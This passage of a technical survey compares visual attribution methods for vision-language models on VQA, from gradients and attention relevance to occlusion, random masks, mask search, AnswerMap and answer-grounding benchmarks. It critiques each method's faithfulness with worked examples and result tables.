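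Agreement with people was much weaker. On 1,374 question-image pairs, the maps had a rank correlation of 0.136 with maps of where people looked to answer, while random maps score zero. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the model as surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions, but that seems too generous for such a low correlation. The maps may instead have been reasonably faithful to a model that often used something other than what people use.

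One of their examples fits this reading. When asked "What is the person hitting?", a version of the model answered "Tennis ball", and they concluded from the map that it had relied on context rather than the ball itself. That may be right, but a coarse grid can also miss an object as small as a tennis ball. The map also can't show whether the context was the court or just the wording of the question.

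A clear map also doesn't mean that the model favoured the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a classifier was almost certain that it showed an airliner and gave "tiger cat" a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as robustness to manipulated images, but it also shows that Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for an answer to which the model gives almost no probability. Every map should therefore be shown with the model's score for the answer being explained.

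### Saturated gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient describes the score only for small changes, and a model with more evidence than it needs may not respond to small changes at all. Suppose that the two red mugs supply evidence $a$ and $c$ for "red", and that the score is their sum, capped at one:

$$F(a,c) = \min(a + c,\, 1), \qquad a = c = 1$$

The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change to either mug has no effect. This is called saturation, and it makes both gradients zero, so the map is blank on the only two regions that matter.

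Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a path instead. The path runs from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, suppose the reference has no evidence from either mug. At step $t$ the total evidence is $2t$. Both gradients are 1 until $t = 0.5$, where the total reaches the cap, and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 0.5, so each mug gets a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the scores of the real image and the reference. The method guarantees that the scores sum to this difference for any network that is smooth enough.

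In practice, the integral becomes a sum over dozens or hundreds of steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass. The scores also depend on the reference, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the photograph matches it. With a black reference, a black laptop gets a score of zero however much the model relied on it. Most images along the path are also dimmed copies of the photograph, and the model may rarely have seen such images in training.

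The choice of target score can also cause saturation. When a VLM outputs "red" with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logit of "red" is $1 - p$. At $p = 0.999$ this is only 0.001, and the gradients in earlier layers shrink with it. Plotting code then stretches these tiny values, which may be little more than rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, over the full colour range. Using the raw logit as the target score avoids this, as does using the difference between the log-probabilities of "red" and "blue", which equals the difference between their logits.

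### Relevance through the layers of a transformer

Attention rollout treats every head as equally important and produces the same map for every answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use gradients to correct both faults. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight in the matrix $A$ by the gradient of the answer score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

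$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

Suppose one head gives the mug a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5, and another gives it 0.8 with a gradient of −0.4. The products are 0.30 and −0.32. The negative product is set to zero, so the average is 0.15. A plain average of the weights would have been 0.7, mostly from the second head, whose attention to the mug lowered the score. The gradient also depends on what the attended token contains. An attention step adds up the tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so if nothing in the mug's vector affects the answer, the gradient of its weight is zero.

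To follow information through the layers, they keep a relevance matrix $R$, in which each row lists how much every input token has contributed to one position. It starts as the identity matrix, since each token at first contains only itself. Each self-attention layer then updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Suppose the laptop token has a corrected weight of 0.4 on the mug in layer 1, and the question token has corrected weights of 0.05 on the mug and 0.3 on the laptop in layer 2. All other corrected weights are zero. After layer 1, the laptop's row contains 1 for itself and 0.4 for the mug. After layer 2, the question token's row contains 0.3 for the laptop and 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.17 for the mug, most of which (0.12) comes through the laptop.

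This update is enough for VisualBERT, a VQA model that places words and image regions in one sequence. LXMERT, another transformer from the same period, processes text and image in separate streams and joins them by cross-attention, in which the tokens of one stream attend to those of the other. It needs four matrices. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ track relevance within the text and within the image and start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ track relevance between the two and start at zero. When text tokens attend to image regions, the updates are

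$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

The first update accounts for earlier mixing among image regions and among words, so a region also receives relevance if its information had already mixed into the attended region. The second accounts for text information that had entered the image stream and now returns to the text. The bars on $\bar{R}$ mark a rescaling that gives a token's own contribution the same weight as the total from all other tokens. When text tokens attend to each other, $R^{ti}$ also grows by $\bar{A}R^{ti}$, because the image information they already contain passes between them. The final highlight is the row of $R^{ti}$ for the summary token, which the classifier uses to predict the answer.

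Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 random questions from the VQA validation set. They removed image regions step by step and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map ranks regions well, removing the least relevant first should keep accuracy high, and removing the most relevant first should bring it down quickly. These are the results for LXMERT:

| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Gap |
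|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 63.24 | 51.10 | 12.14 |
| Their earlier method, with relevance propagation | 61.46 | 52.75 | 8.71 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 60.90 | 52.82 | 8.08 |
| Attention in the last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 7.17 |
| Attention rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 1.41 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 60.08 | 59.21 | 0.87 |

The relevance propagation in two of these rows, usually called LRP, distributes the answer score backwards layer by layer, keeping the total fixed. It needs custom code for every type of layer. Chefer and colleagues found that adding LRP to their method brought no benefit on the image tests, with scores of 62.41 and 51.10, and they advise leaving it out.

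A variant deliberately broken by keeping only the newest term of each update scored 60.41 in one direction and 60.40 in the other, which is probably close to what an arbitrary order of regions would give. By that standard, Grad-CAM was barely informative here. But this was Grad-CAM adapted to attention maps, so the result isn't evidence against the original method on convolutional features.

The spread between methods is small partly because LXMERT can answer many questions without the image. The test also measured accuracy rather than the score of the model's own answer, so removing a region that had misled the model counts as an improvement. On image regions in VisualBERT, the method performed about as well as the group's earlier method and better than the others. Most of its advantage on images therefore came from the cross-attention rules, which a VLM that processes image and text as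 a single sequence doesn't use.

### One map per answer token

Most generative VLMs have that single sequence, so the simple update works for them too. The experimenter backpropagates from the score of one answer token, such as "red", and reads the row for the position that predicted it. This can require a lot of memory. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 1,024 heads and a sequence of about 630 tokens, the attention matrices take roughly 0.8 GB at two bytes per value, and their gradients take the same amount. At 4,000 tokens, each set would take about 33 GB. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention doesn't store or return these matrices, so the model has to run in a slower mode.

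*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes highlights without attention weights or backpropagation. A VLM chooses its next word by comparing its internal vector at the current position with a learned vector $w$ for every word. The method makes the same comparison at the visual tokens. The raw map is the positive part of $F^v w_t$, where $F^v$ holds the visual tokens' vectors and $w_t$ is the learned vector for the answer token $t$. If the answer is "fork", a patch is bright when its vector points towards the vector for "fork".

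Raw maps of this kind share a lot with the maps of earlier words. In one of their examples, the map for "fork" also lit up the plate, because "plate" came earlier in the sentence. Li and colleagues therefore average the maps of all earlier tokens, prompt included, into a context map $E$, giving more weight to the tokens whose own vectors point towards the current word. They subtract as much of $E$ as fits the raw map $A$ best:

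$$s = \arg\min_s \|A - sE\|^2 = \frac{\langle A, E\rangle}{\langle E, E\rangle}, \qquad A' = [A - sE]_+$$

A filter then removes isolated bright spots. An evaluation on captions for 5,000 images compared the maps that Qwen2-VL-2B produced for object words with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, rose from 21.23% for the raw map to 27.37%. Raw attention reached 8.20%, and a version of LRP for transformers reached 9.92%.

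They describe the subtraction as estimated causal inference, but it never changes the image or the model. The structure of generative models gives another reason to doubt the causal claim. In these models, the visual tokens' vectors after the last layer feed into nothing else, because the answer position has already collected its information from earlier layers. If the readout uses these final vectors, it shows which places in the image the model associates with a word, but changing the vectors would not change the answer.

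Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, refined the readout in two ways. Each visual token contains information from around its patch, so reading tokens one by one produces scattered fragments. To reduce this, they ran the image at full, three-quarter and half size, which places the patch borders differently, and averaged the three maps. They also changed the weights in the context map to favour earlier tokens whose predicted next words overlap least with those of the current token, whereas Li and colleagues had given the most weight to the most related tokens. Both rules improved the maps despite being nearly opposite, so it is unclear exactly what subtracting the context map removes.

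Li and colleagues had rejected deletion tests because an altered image changes the text that the model writes. Liang and colleagues solved this by holding the original caption fixed and rescoring the same word. They deleted the tenth of the pixels that each method ranked highest and recorded the drop in the word's log-probability:

| Model | Raw readout | Li and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
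|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 | 0.758 | 1.043 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 | 0.968 | 1.260 |

A drop of 1.205 leaves a word with about 30% of its original probability. The table has no random regions as a control, but the low values for the raw readout on the InternVL models show that masking a tenth of the image can reduce a word's probability very little, so masking alone is unlikely to explain drops above 1. The refined maps do find regions that influence object words, although there are doubts about how they find them. The full procedure took 1.93 seconds per image, compared with 1.61 for the Token Activation Map.

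These tests used captions, and the subtraction is harder to get right in VQA because the question usually names the evidence. In an invented example, the raw map for "red" is (4, 1, 3, 0) over the mug, the laptop, the second mug and the window, and the words "mug next to the laptop" in the question give a context map of (2, 1, 1, 0). The best fit is $s = 12/6 = 2$, the remainder is (0, −1, 1, 0), and the final highlight is on the second mug alone. The analysis by Liang and colleagues predicts this kind of error, since they show that the subtraction is unbiased only if the true evidence does not overlap with the context map. For short VQA answers, it is worth looking at the map both before and after the subtraction.

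### When the units no longer match places in the image

Drawing any of these maps requires units with known positions in the image, which some VLMs don't preserve well. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token, so a map of its visual tokens can't show anything finer than a block. Gradients taken before the merger recover the finer grid, but attention weights and word readouts from the language model can't. Other models merge similar tokens wherever they lie in the image. One score may then belong to several separate patches, and mapping it requires a record of which patches went into each token. Some models compress the whole image into a few dozen learned summary tokens that have no position. For these, only gradients carried back into the vision encoder or to the pixels yield a map.

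In a model with two vision encoders, a Grad-CAM map from one encoder omits everything that reached the answer through the other. Rescaling the two maps to the same colour range and averaging them would give a nearly irrelevant encoder as much weight as the important one. Adding the two encoders' products of gradient and feature before any rescaling is safer, because these products estimate changes in the same target score. Carrying the gradient back to the pixels also works, since both encoders start from the same photograph, though pixel gradients tend to be noisy. Pixel gradients also cover all the points at which image features enter Qwen3-VL's language model.

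All of these methods need the model's weights, or at least its internal vectors. They don't work on closed models, which companies offer only through an interface that returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few output tokens. Running Grad-CAM on an open model that gives the same answer would explain the open model, not the closed one. With a closed model, the experimenter can change only the image and the question.

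## Highlights computed by changing the image

A gradient estimates how an answer's score would respond to a small change in the image. A more direct method is to change the image and measure how the score responds. This works on any model that returns a score, including some closed ones, and the change can be as large as removing a whole object. But it takes more runs of the model, from 16 to several thousand per highlight, and the result depends on which regions the experimenter removes together and what replaces them.

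### Covering one region at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a classifier by occlusion, sliding a grey square across photographs and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel.

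For a VQA model, the experimenter keeps the question fixed and scores the original answer every time. If $S(I)$ is the target score for the full image and $I_{-i}$ is the image without region $i$, the region's leave-one-out score is

$$o_i = S(I) - S(I_{-i})$$

An 8 × 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for each cell and one for the full image.

In the mug example, the leave-one-out scores are 0.10 for the mug A, 0.05 for the laptop B, 0.02 for the second red mug C and 0 for the window D. Removing both mugs causes a drop of 0.60, but their separate scores add up to only 0.12, because when one mug is removed, the other still supports the answer. The map also ranks the laptop above the second mug, although the second mug can keep the answer at "red" without A and the laptop can't.

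The scores correctly measure the effect of removing one region, but they are misleading as a list of the evidence the model can use. The same redundancy can occur with a single large mug, because covering one cell of a fine grid leaves red visible in the neighbouring cells, so every cell may look unimportant. Covering a larger square helps with the single mug but not with two mugs at opposite ends of a desk. Testing all pairs of cells on an 8 × 8 grid would take 2,016 runs, and testing all triples 41,664, so methods that deal with redundancy have to choose which combinations to test.

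### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, choose the combinations at random. For each mask, they keep every cell of a coarse grid with probability $p$ and drop it otherwise. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, which gives the mask soft edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels. The model scores each of the $N$ masked images, and a pixel $\lambda$ receives

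$$R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(I \odot M_j)\,M_j(\lambda)$$

where $M_j(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $j$ keeps the pixel and 0 if it turns the pixel black. Apart from the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is the model's average score over the masks that keep the pixel. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and avoids speckled patterns, to which a network's score can react erratically.

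Four regions allow sixteen combinations, and the table in the first section gives nine of them. Suppose that the window makes no difference in the other seven and that a blank image leaves "red" at 0.20. With $p = 0.5$, the average scores are:

| Region | Leave-one-out score | Average score when the region is kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, the mug | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| C, the second mug | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| B, the laptop | 0.05 | 0.62 |
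| D, the window | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Half of the masks that keep C remove A, and C makes a large difference in those, so C moves up from third place to just behind A. The window's score of 0.58 is the average over all sixteen combinations, so an irrelevant region gets the average score rather than zero, and only the differences between regions' scores are informative.

If $p$ is close to 1, a mask rarely removes both mugs, and the map has the same blind spot as occlusion. Sampling noise also affects the map. With 100 masks, about 50 keep any given region, and in this example their average would typically be off by about 0.03, almost as much as the gap between A and C. Real images have many more regions with smaller effects, so one highlight takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs, according to *AnswerMap* (2026).

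Like Grad-CAM, the method gives a separate map for each answer. When a classifier labeled a photograph of sheep as "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

### Optimising the mask

Xing and colleagues search for a good mask with gradients. Their target score $S$ is the summed log-probability of the answer tokens that depend on the image, selected by the blurring comparison described in the first section. The mask $M$ is 1 where the original photograph $I$ stays and 0 where a blurred copy $\tilde{I}$ replaces it. The optimisation looks for

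$$\min_M \; S\big(I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1-M)\big) \;-\; S\big(I \odot (1-M) + \tilde{I} \odot M\big) \;+\; g(M)$$

and the highlight is $1 - M$, the part that the mask blurs. The first term is the deletion objective: the score should be low when the highlighted part is blurred. The second is the insertion objective, under which the score should be high when only the highlighted part is sharp. The penalty $g$ keeps the highlight small and smooth.

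This objective can find redundant evidence. Using the probabilities of "red" for simplicity, a highlight on A alone gives 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05, since removing A barely lowers the probability. A highlight on A and B gives 0.55 − 0.77 = −0.22, and one on both mugs gives 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55. Adding the laptop to the two mugs lowers the value only to −0.60, so if the penalty for the extra area is more than 0.05, the highlight covers just the two mugs.

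Xing and colleagues evaluated the maps by removing pixels in order of how strongly they were highlighted, or adding them to a blurred image in that order, and averaging the score across the steps. They kept only questions for which every tested model clearly needed the image, 34% of those in the CV-Bench benchmark. On these questions, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, their highlights scored 0.402 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.965 on insertion (higher is better). Grad-CAM scored 0.651 and 0.587, and Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted relevance method scored 0.869 and 0.461. An arbitrary order of pixels should score about the same on both measures, so the relevance method did worse than an arbitrary order.

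The size of the lead is unsurprising, because the method optimises nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. The lead shows that better maps exist than the gradient methods find, but it is weaker evidence of how much to trust a particular map. The choice of tokens mattered little. When Xing and colleagues scored the whole sentence instead, the insertion score fell from 0.811 to 0.784 on the MMVP benchmark and rose by 0.002 on CV-Bench.

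Each optimisation step runs the model on two altered images and backpropagates through both. A highlight took 7.4 seconds on average. An older variant, which optimises separate masks for deletion and insertion, took 19.1 seconds and scored slightly better overall. The method masks the photograph before any encoder processes it, so it also works on models with several vision encoders. But the experimenter needs the model's weights, and the search has nothing to optimise when the answer's score is about the same with and without the image.

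### Searching region by region

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, replace the gradients with a greedy search, in a method they call EAGLE. They divide the image into about 64 irregular patches that follow colour edges. For a set of patches $R$ out of all patches $V$, and a single answer token $a$, the objective is

$$F(R) = p(a \mid R) + \big(1 - p(a \mid V \setminus R)\big)$$

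The first part rewards sets that are sufficient for the token, and the second rewards sets that are necessary. For several tokens, the method adds up the values. It ranks every patch by first picking the one with the highest $F$, then repeatedly adding the one that raises $F$ most.

In the mug example, A alone scores 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95, C scores 0.77, B 0.45 and D 0.40, so the search starts with A. In the second round, adding B gives 1.22 and adding C gives 1.55, so the second mug comes second. Occlusion ranked it below the laptop, but removing A reveals that the second mug is necessary.

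Ranking $n$ patches takes $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 patches. Each evaluation runs the model twice, once with only the chosen patches and once with only the others, so 64 patches take 4,160 runs. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measured count of 4,090 to 4,250 runs per map for greedy search on two VLMs. Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE takes 221 seconds per VQA highlight on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 31 seconds for the optimised masks of Xing and colleagues. EAGLE used less memory, 17 GB compared with 33 GB, because it stores no gradients.

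Chen and colleagues compared their rankings with the optimised masks and with LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method. These are the average improvements in the insertion score over the better of the two, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B:

| Tokens scored | Captions | VQA |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Only tokens that change when the whole image is masked | 36.6% | 20.6% |

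The method's gains were clearly smaller on VQA than on captions when measured over the same kind of tokens. The introduction to their paper cites similar figures, 20.0% for captions and 20.6% for VQA, but the first is for all tokens and the second only for the image-dependent ones.

Their explanation is that much of a VQA answer comes from reasoning and language priors rather than from visual evidence. LLaVA-CAM's scores on the VQA questions support this. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, its insertion score was 0.776 and its deletion score was 0.775, so the answer's average token probability stayed high whichever part of the image was missing. When the score hardly depends on the image regions, no ranking of them can gain much. Dropping the tokens that don't depend on the image partly solves this problem and increases the gain on VQA. The gain is still smaller than on captions, probably because a question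 also makes some of the remaining tokens easier to guess.

Gu and colleagues point out that greedy search can still miss evidence that works only in combination. If a shop's name spans two patches and neither half is legible alone, adding either half to an empty image gains nothing, so the search is unlikely to start with either one. They therefore sample masks with a fixed number of patches, keep the best ones, make the patches in those masks more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeat. The greedy search missed little on simple questions. On POPE, which consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, starting the search from one of these masks raised the insertion score only from 0.9305 to 0.9353 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

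Both groups also used such masks to explain wrong answers, looking for regions whose removal would make the model give the correct answer. For example, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon lying partly under a fork but found it once Chen and colleagues removed the head of the fork. Gu and colleagues corrected 94.44% of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using one mask per answer.

That number is weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because a yes/no answer is easy to flip if one can try dozens of masks. LLaVA-CAM's rankings were no better than arbitrary on these questions, with an insertion score of 0.3745 and a deletion score of 0.3919, yet trying every possible cut-off still corrected 69.63% of the answers.

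### Asking about rows and columns

AnswerMap reduces the number of runs to 16 for an 8 × 8 map. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and shows the model each band alone, with no other part of the image and no indication of where the band came from. The prompt asks whether the query is present in the band, and the model has to answer yes or no. The method reads the logits $z$ of the two words at the first answer token and converts them into a probability of "yes". For row $i$ this is

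$$p_i^{\text{row}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The columns work the same way. The value of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

A table of all such products is called an outer product. It fills $K^2$ cells from $2K$ runs, so a grid of 8 rows and 8 columns takes 16 runs to fill its 64 cells, whereas occlusion needs 65.

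This shortcut can highlight cells that contain no match. For example, if the query is "a red mug" and a 3 × 3 grid has one red mug in the top left cell and another in the bottom right, the outer rows and columns each get 0.9, and the middle row and column get 0.1. Both mug cells then score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but so do the top right and bottom left cells, which contain no mug. This happens because the answers can be used to identify which rows and columns contain a match, but not which row goes with which column.

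The width of the bands also matters, because a very thin strip shows too little of the image to recognise anything. On a sample of referring expressions, agreement with the model's own pointing was best at $K = 6$ and nearly vanished at $K = 40$. One remedy combines two coarse grids, with 3 and 5 bands in each direction, which again takes 16 runs. Because the band edges of the two grids fall in different places, multiplying the enlarged maps gives seven steps in each direction.

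*AnswerMap* reports two tests, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B. The first test asks the model to point at a described object and checks whether the map is high there. The score is the AUC, the chance that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, on 800 descriptions from RefCOCOg. In the second test, the experimenters greyed out the 8 highest of 64 cells and counted how often a correct answer changed, with 400 questions from TextVQA, which are about text in photographs, and 800 from GQA, which are about objects and their relations:

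| Method | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 bands | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| AnswerMap, 3 and 5 bands | 0.853 | 52.3% | – |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map (Li and colleagues) | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
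| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The result for attention looks worse than earlier findings because the test used whole layers without removing attention sinks. The experimenters also tried selecting localization heads image by image, which did no better than chance, but they did not run the published procedure, which selects heads on a separate set of examples. The result also varies with the model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer had an AUC of 0.634.

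AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the deletion test is also specific to one model. On the three other models, the two methods were almost tied on TextVQA, at 51.1% and 50.3%, 45.8% and 45.0%, and 50.4% and 50.0%. These results suggest that AnswerMap finds regions about as important as those occlusion finds, with a quarter of the runs. On Qwen3-VL-4B, AnswerMap took 0.41 seconds per map and occlusion took 1.80.

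### What the band questions say about the original answer

To answer "What colour is the mug next to the laptop?", the model processed the whole photograph and wrote "red". To make the map, it processed 16 strips and answered a different question about each. A strip with the mug may not include the laptop, in which case the model can't check whether the mug is next to it. The map also doesn't use the answer, so it would be the same if the model had answered "blue". Raw attention has the same limitation.

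*AnswerMap* describes each band question as a test of sufficiency, but a band is sufficient only if the model still answers "red" when it receives only that band. Recognising that a band contains the query is a weaker result. The agreement test has a similar gap because it compares the map with another location task and involves no VQA answer. It shows only that the model locates objects consistently in two formats.

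The paper also claims that its method guarantees reliance on the image. This is true of the map, which is flat for a blank image and follows the new photograph when the image is replaced. It isn't true of an answer in words, which the model still generates in the usual way, with its language prior. The height of the map's peak predicted whether an answer had needed the image no better than chance (AUC 0.49), so a sharp highlight can accompany an answer that came from the question.

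Only the deletion test concerns the original answer, because it alone gives the model the original question again with the highlighted region missing. The difference between 53.4% and 8.2% is good evidence that the map usually finds regions that matter on TextVQA. The random control doesn't match the compact shape of AnswerMap's regions, which may exaggerate the difference somewhat, but occlusion doesn't require compact regions and did nearly as well.

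The averages do not show whether a particular highlighted region mattered to the answer. Deleting the region left the answer unchanged for nearly half of the TextVQA questions and more than three quarters of the GQA questions. Some of these answers may have become less probable without changing, as "red" does when A disappears. In other cases, other parts of the image may have supported the same answer, or the highlight may have been wrong. The only way to find out whether the region mattered for a given question is to run the deletion test on that question, which takes a few more model calls.

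On POPE, the map's peak distinguished correct claims that an object was present from false ones with an AUC of 0.833. *AnswerMap* interprets this to mean that a hallucinated object has no location in the image. But deleting the highlighted region changed 69.5% of the false claims, while deleting a random region changed 11.2%, so most false claims did depend on a particular part of the image, perhaps an object that resembled the one in the question. Chen and colleagues found such a case in LLaVA-1.5, which reported a snowboard because the picture contained a surfboard.

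The paper also fed the highlighted region back to the model as an extra close-up, which corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers on TextVQA. But it made about 4% of the 458 right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%, a gain of four questions. A random close-up corrected 38% of the wrong answers, so much of the benefit came from giving the model a second attempt with different input.

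AnswerMap runs on some closed models because it needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first token. *AnswerMap* demonstrates this with GPT-6-sol through its public interface. Occlusion is also possible there for one-word answers. For longer answers, occlusion and EAGLE both need the probability of a fixed text, which many interfaces don't return.

### What to put in the gap

Apart from the band questions, all these methods have to fill the space where a region was, and the fill can affect the answer. A grey fill is simple and removes everything in the region, but it adds a new object with sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. In VQA, a grey patch beside the laptop might lead the model to answer "grey" to the question about the mug's colour. A grey patch with the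 exact outline of the mug would still show that there is a mug. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes another early variant of occlusion that used patches of random pixel values, which avoid a uniform colour but add a strong texture.

Blurring a region adds less new content to the image, but it also leaves more of the original information in place. A blurred red mug is still a red patch, so the model may still answer a question about its colour, which would make the mug look unimportant. Small print, however, becomes illegible when blurred. Petsiuk and colleagues found that good classifiers often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings, so they used a constant colour when removing regions and blur when adding regions to an empty image.

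Xing and colleagues compared three fills for their optimised masks on the MMStar benchmark. The insertion score was 0.953 with blur, 0.838 with noise and 0.805 with a blank fill, while the deletion scores were much closer, at 0.292, 0.295 and 0.317. They attribute blur's advantage to blurred images being closest to natural ones. Part of the advantage may also come from the blurred background, which still shows the layout of the scene and can help the model answer. A high insertion score with blur therefore doesn't prove that the highlighted region alone is sufficient.

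Using grey or blur as the fill made almost no difference to AnswerMap's deletion results on TextVQA, where 53.4% of answers changed with grey and 54.0% with blur. Similar results would be expected there, since both fills make text unreadable. The paper did not test blur on GQA, where many questions are about colours and large shapes.

With an open VLM, the experimenter can also remove the region's visual tokens and leave the photograph unchanged. This adds no grey square or smear, but neighbouring tokens may still contain information about the mug, in which case the method understates the mug's influence. In a model such as Qwen3-VL, the experimenter has to remove the tokens at every layer where image features enter. The remaining tokens should keep their original position numbers, or the model will process the photograph as if its parts had moved.

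If grey and blur give different highlights, the type of question usually determines which one to distrust. Blur is less reliable for questions about colour, while grey is less reliable for questions about anything that a plain patch could be mistaken for. A targeted edit sometimes avoids the choice. Du and colleagues recoloured objects in their photographs, and recolouring the mug from red to blue would likewise leave the scene intact and change only the property the question is about. If the model still answers "red", it took the colour from somewhere else.

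## Boxes, masks and crops produced by the model itself

Some models can return a mask, box or crop showing the evidence for their answer. Asked "What colour is the mug next to the laptop?", such a model answers "red" and also highlights the mug. This highlight requires no gradients or repeated runs, and even a closed model can supply it. However, while an attention or occlusion map measures the network that gave the answer, a mask that the network outputs is another prediction, which can be correct regardless of how the network arrived at the answer.

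Suppose the model took "red" from the second mug, C, or from a language prior about mugs. If someone then asks for its evidence, a model that is good at locating objects will still draw an accurate box around A, because the question describes A. The box would match what people mark but would not show where "red" came from.

### Masks returned with the answer

Researchers call the task of returning such a region answer grounding. Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu (2023), in *Sentence Attention Blocks for Answer Grounding*, define it first as detecting the pixels that can provide evidence for the answer, and then "in other words" as returning the regions used to arrive at it. These tasks differ because a region can be relevant to an answer without having influenced it. Their network can only detect the relevant pixels.

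The network computes feature maps $R_i$ of the image at several scales, in which different channels respond to different candidate regions. A sentence encoder turns the question and the answer into two vectors, which the network joins into one vector $QA$. At each scale, an attention block then computes one weight per channel and multiplies the feature maps by these weights:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(\mathrm{FC}(\operatorname{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{FC}(QA))))\big) \times R_i$$

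FC is a fully connected layer and LN is a normalisation. The softmax pushes the network towards selecting a few channels. The network combines the scales and labels every pixel as evidence or background.

Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu's method takes the answer as an input. For datasets without public answers, they used answers from a separate model, BEiT. The masks would have been identical if a lookup table had supplied the same words. The masks' plausibility, measured by their mean overlap with the annotated masks, was 72.4% on VizWiz-VQA-Grounding and 29.0% on TextVQA-X.

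Benchmarks have usually scored answers and masks separately, often on different datasets. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires both for the same question. Its 1,157 samples include tasks from reading text to counting, and images from street scenes to geometry diagrams. In 314 samples, the image contains no valid evidence for the question, and the model should recognise this and return no mask.

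A judge model gives each answer a score $S_a$ of 1 or 0. The mask score $S_m$ pairs the predicted masks with the annotated ones, adds up the overlaps of the pairs and divides by the larger of the two mask counts, so both missing and surplus masks lower it. The joint score, GROVE, is the average over all samples of

$$S = \sqrt{\max(S_a,\,0.1)\cdot\max(S_m,\,0.1)}$$

A correct answer with a mask score of 0.15 gets $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$, and a wrong answer with a mask score of 0.75 gets $\sqrt{0.075} \approx 0.27$. A system that fails completely on both the answer and the mask still gets 0.1, so the lowest possible score is 10%.

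| System | Correct answers | Mean mask score | GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking + SAM3 | 61.02% | 41.98% | 45.53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B + SAM3 | 53.15% | 39.91% | 43.30% |
| Gemini 3 + SAM3 | 62.32% | 34.99% | 39.63% |
| VRT-RL | 36.30% | 24.25% | 29.02% |

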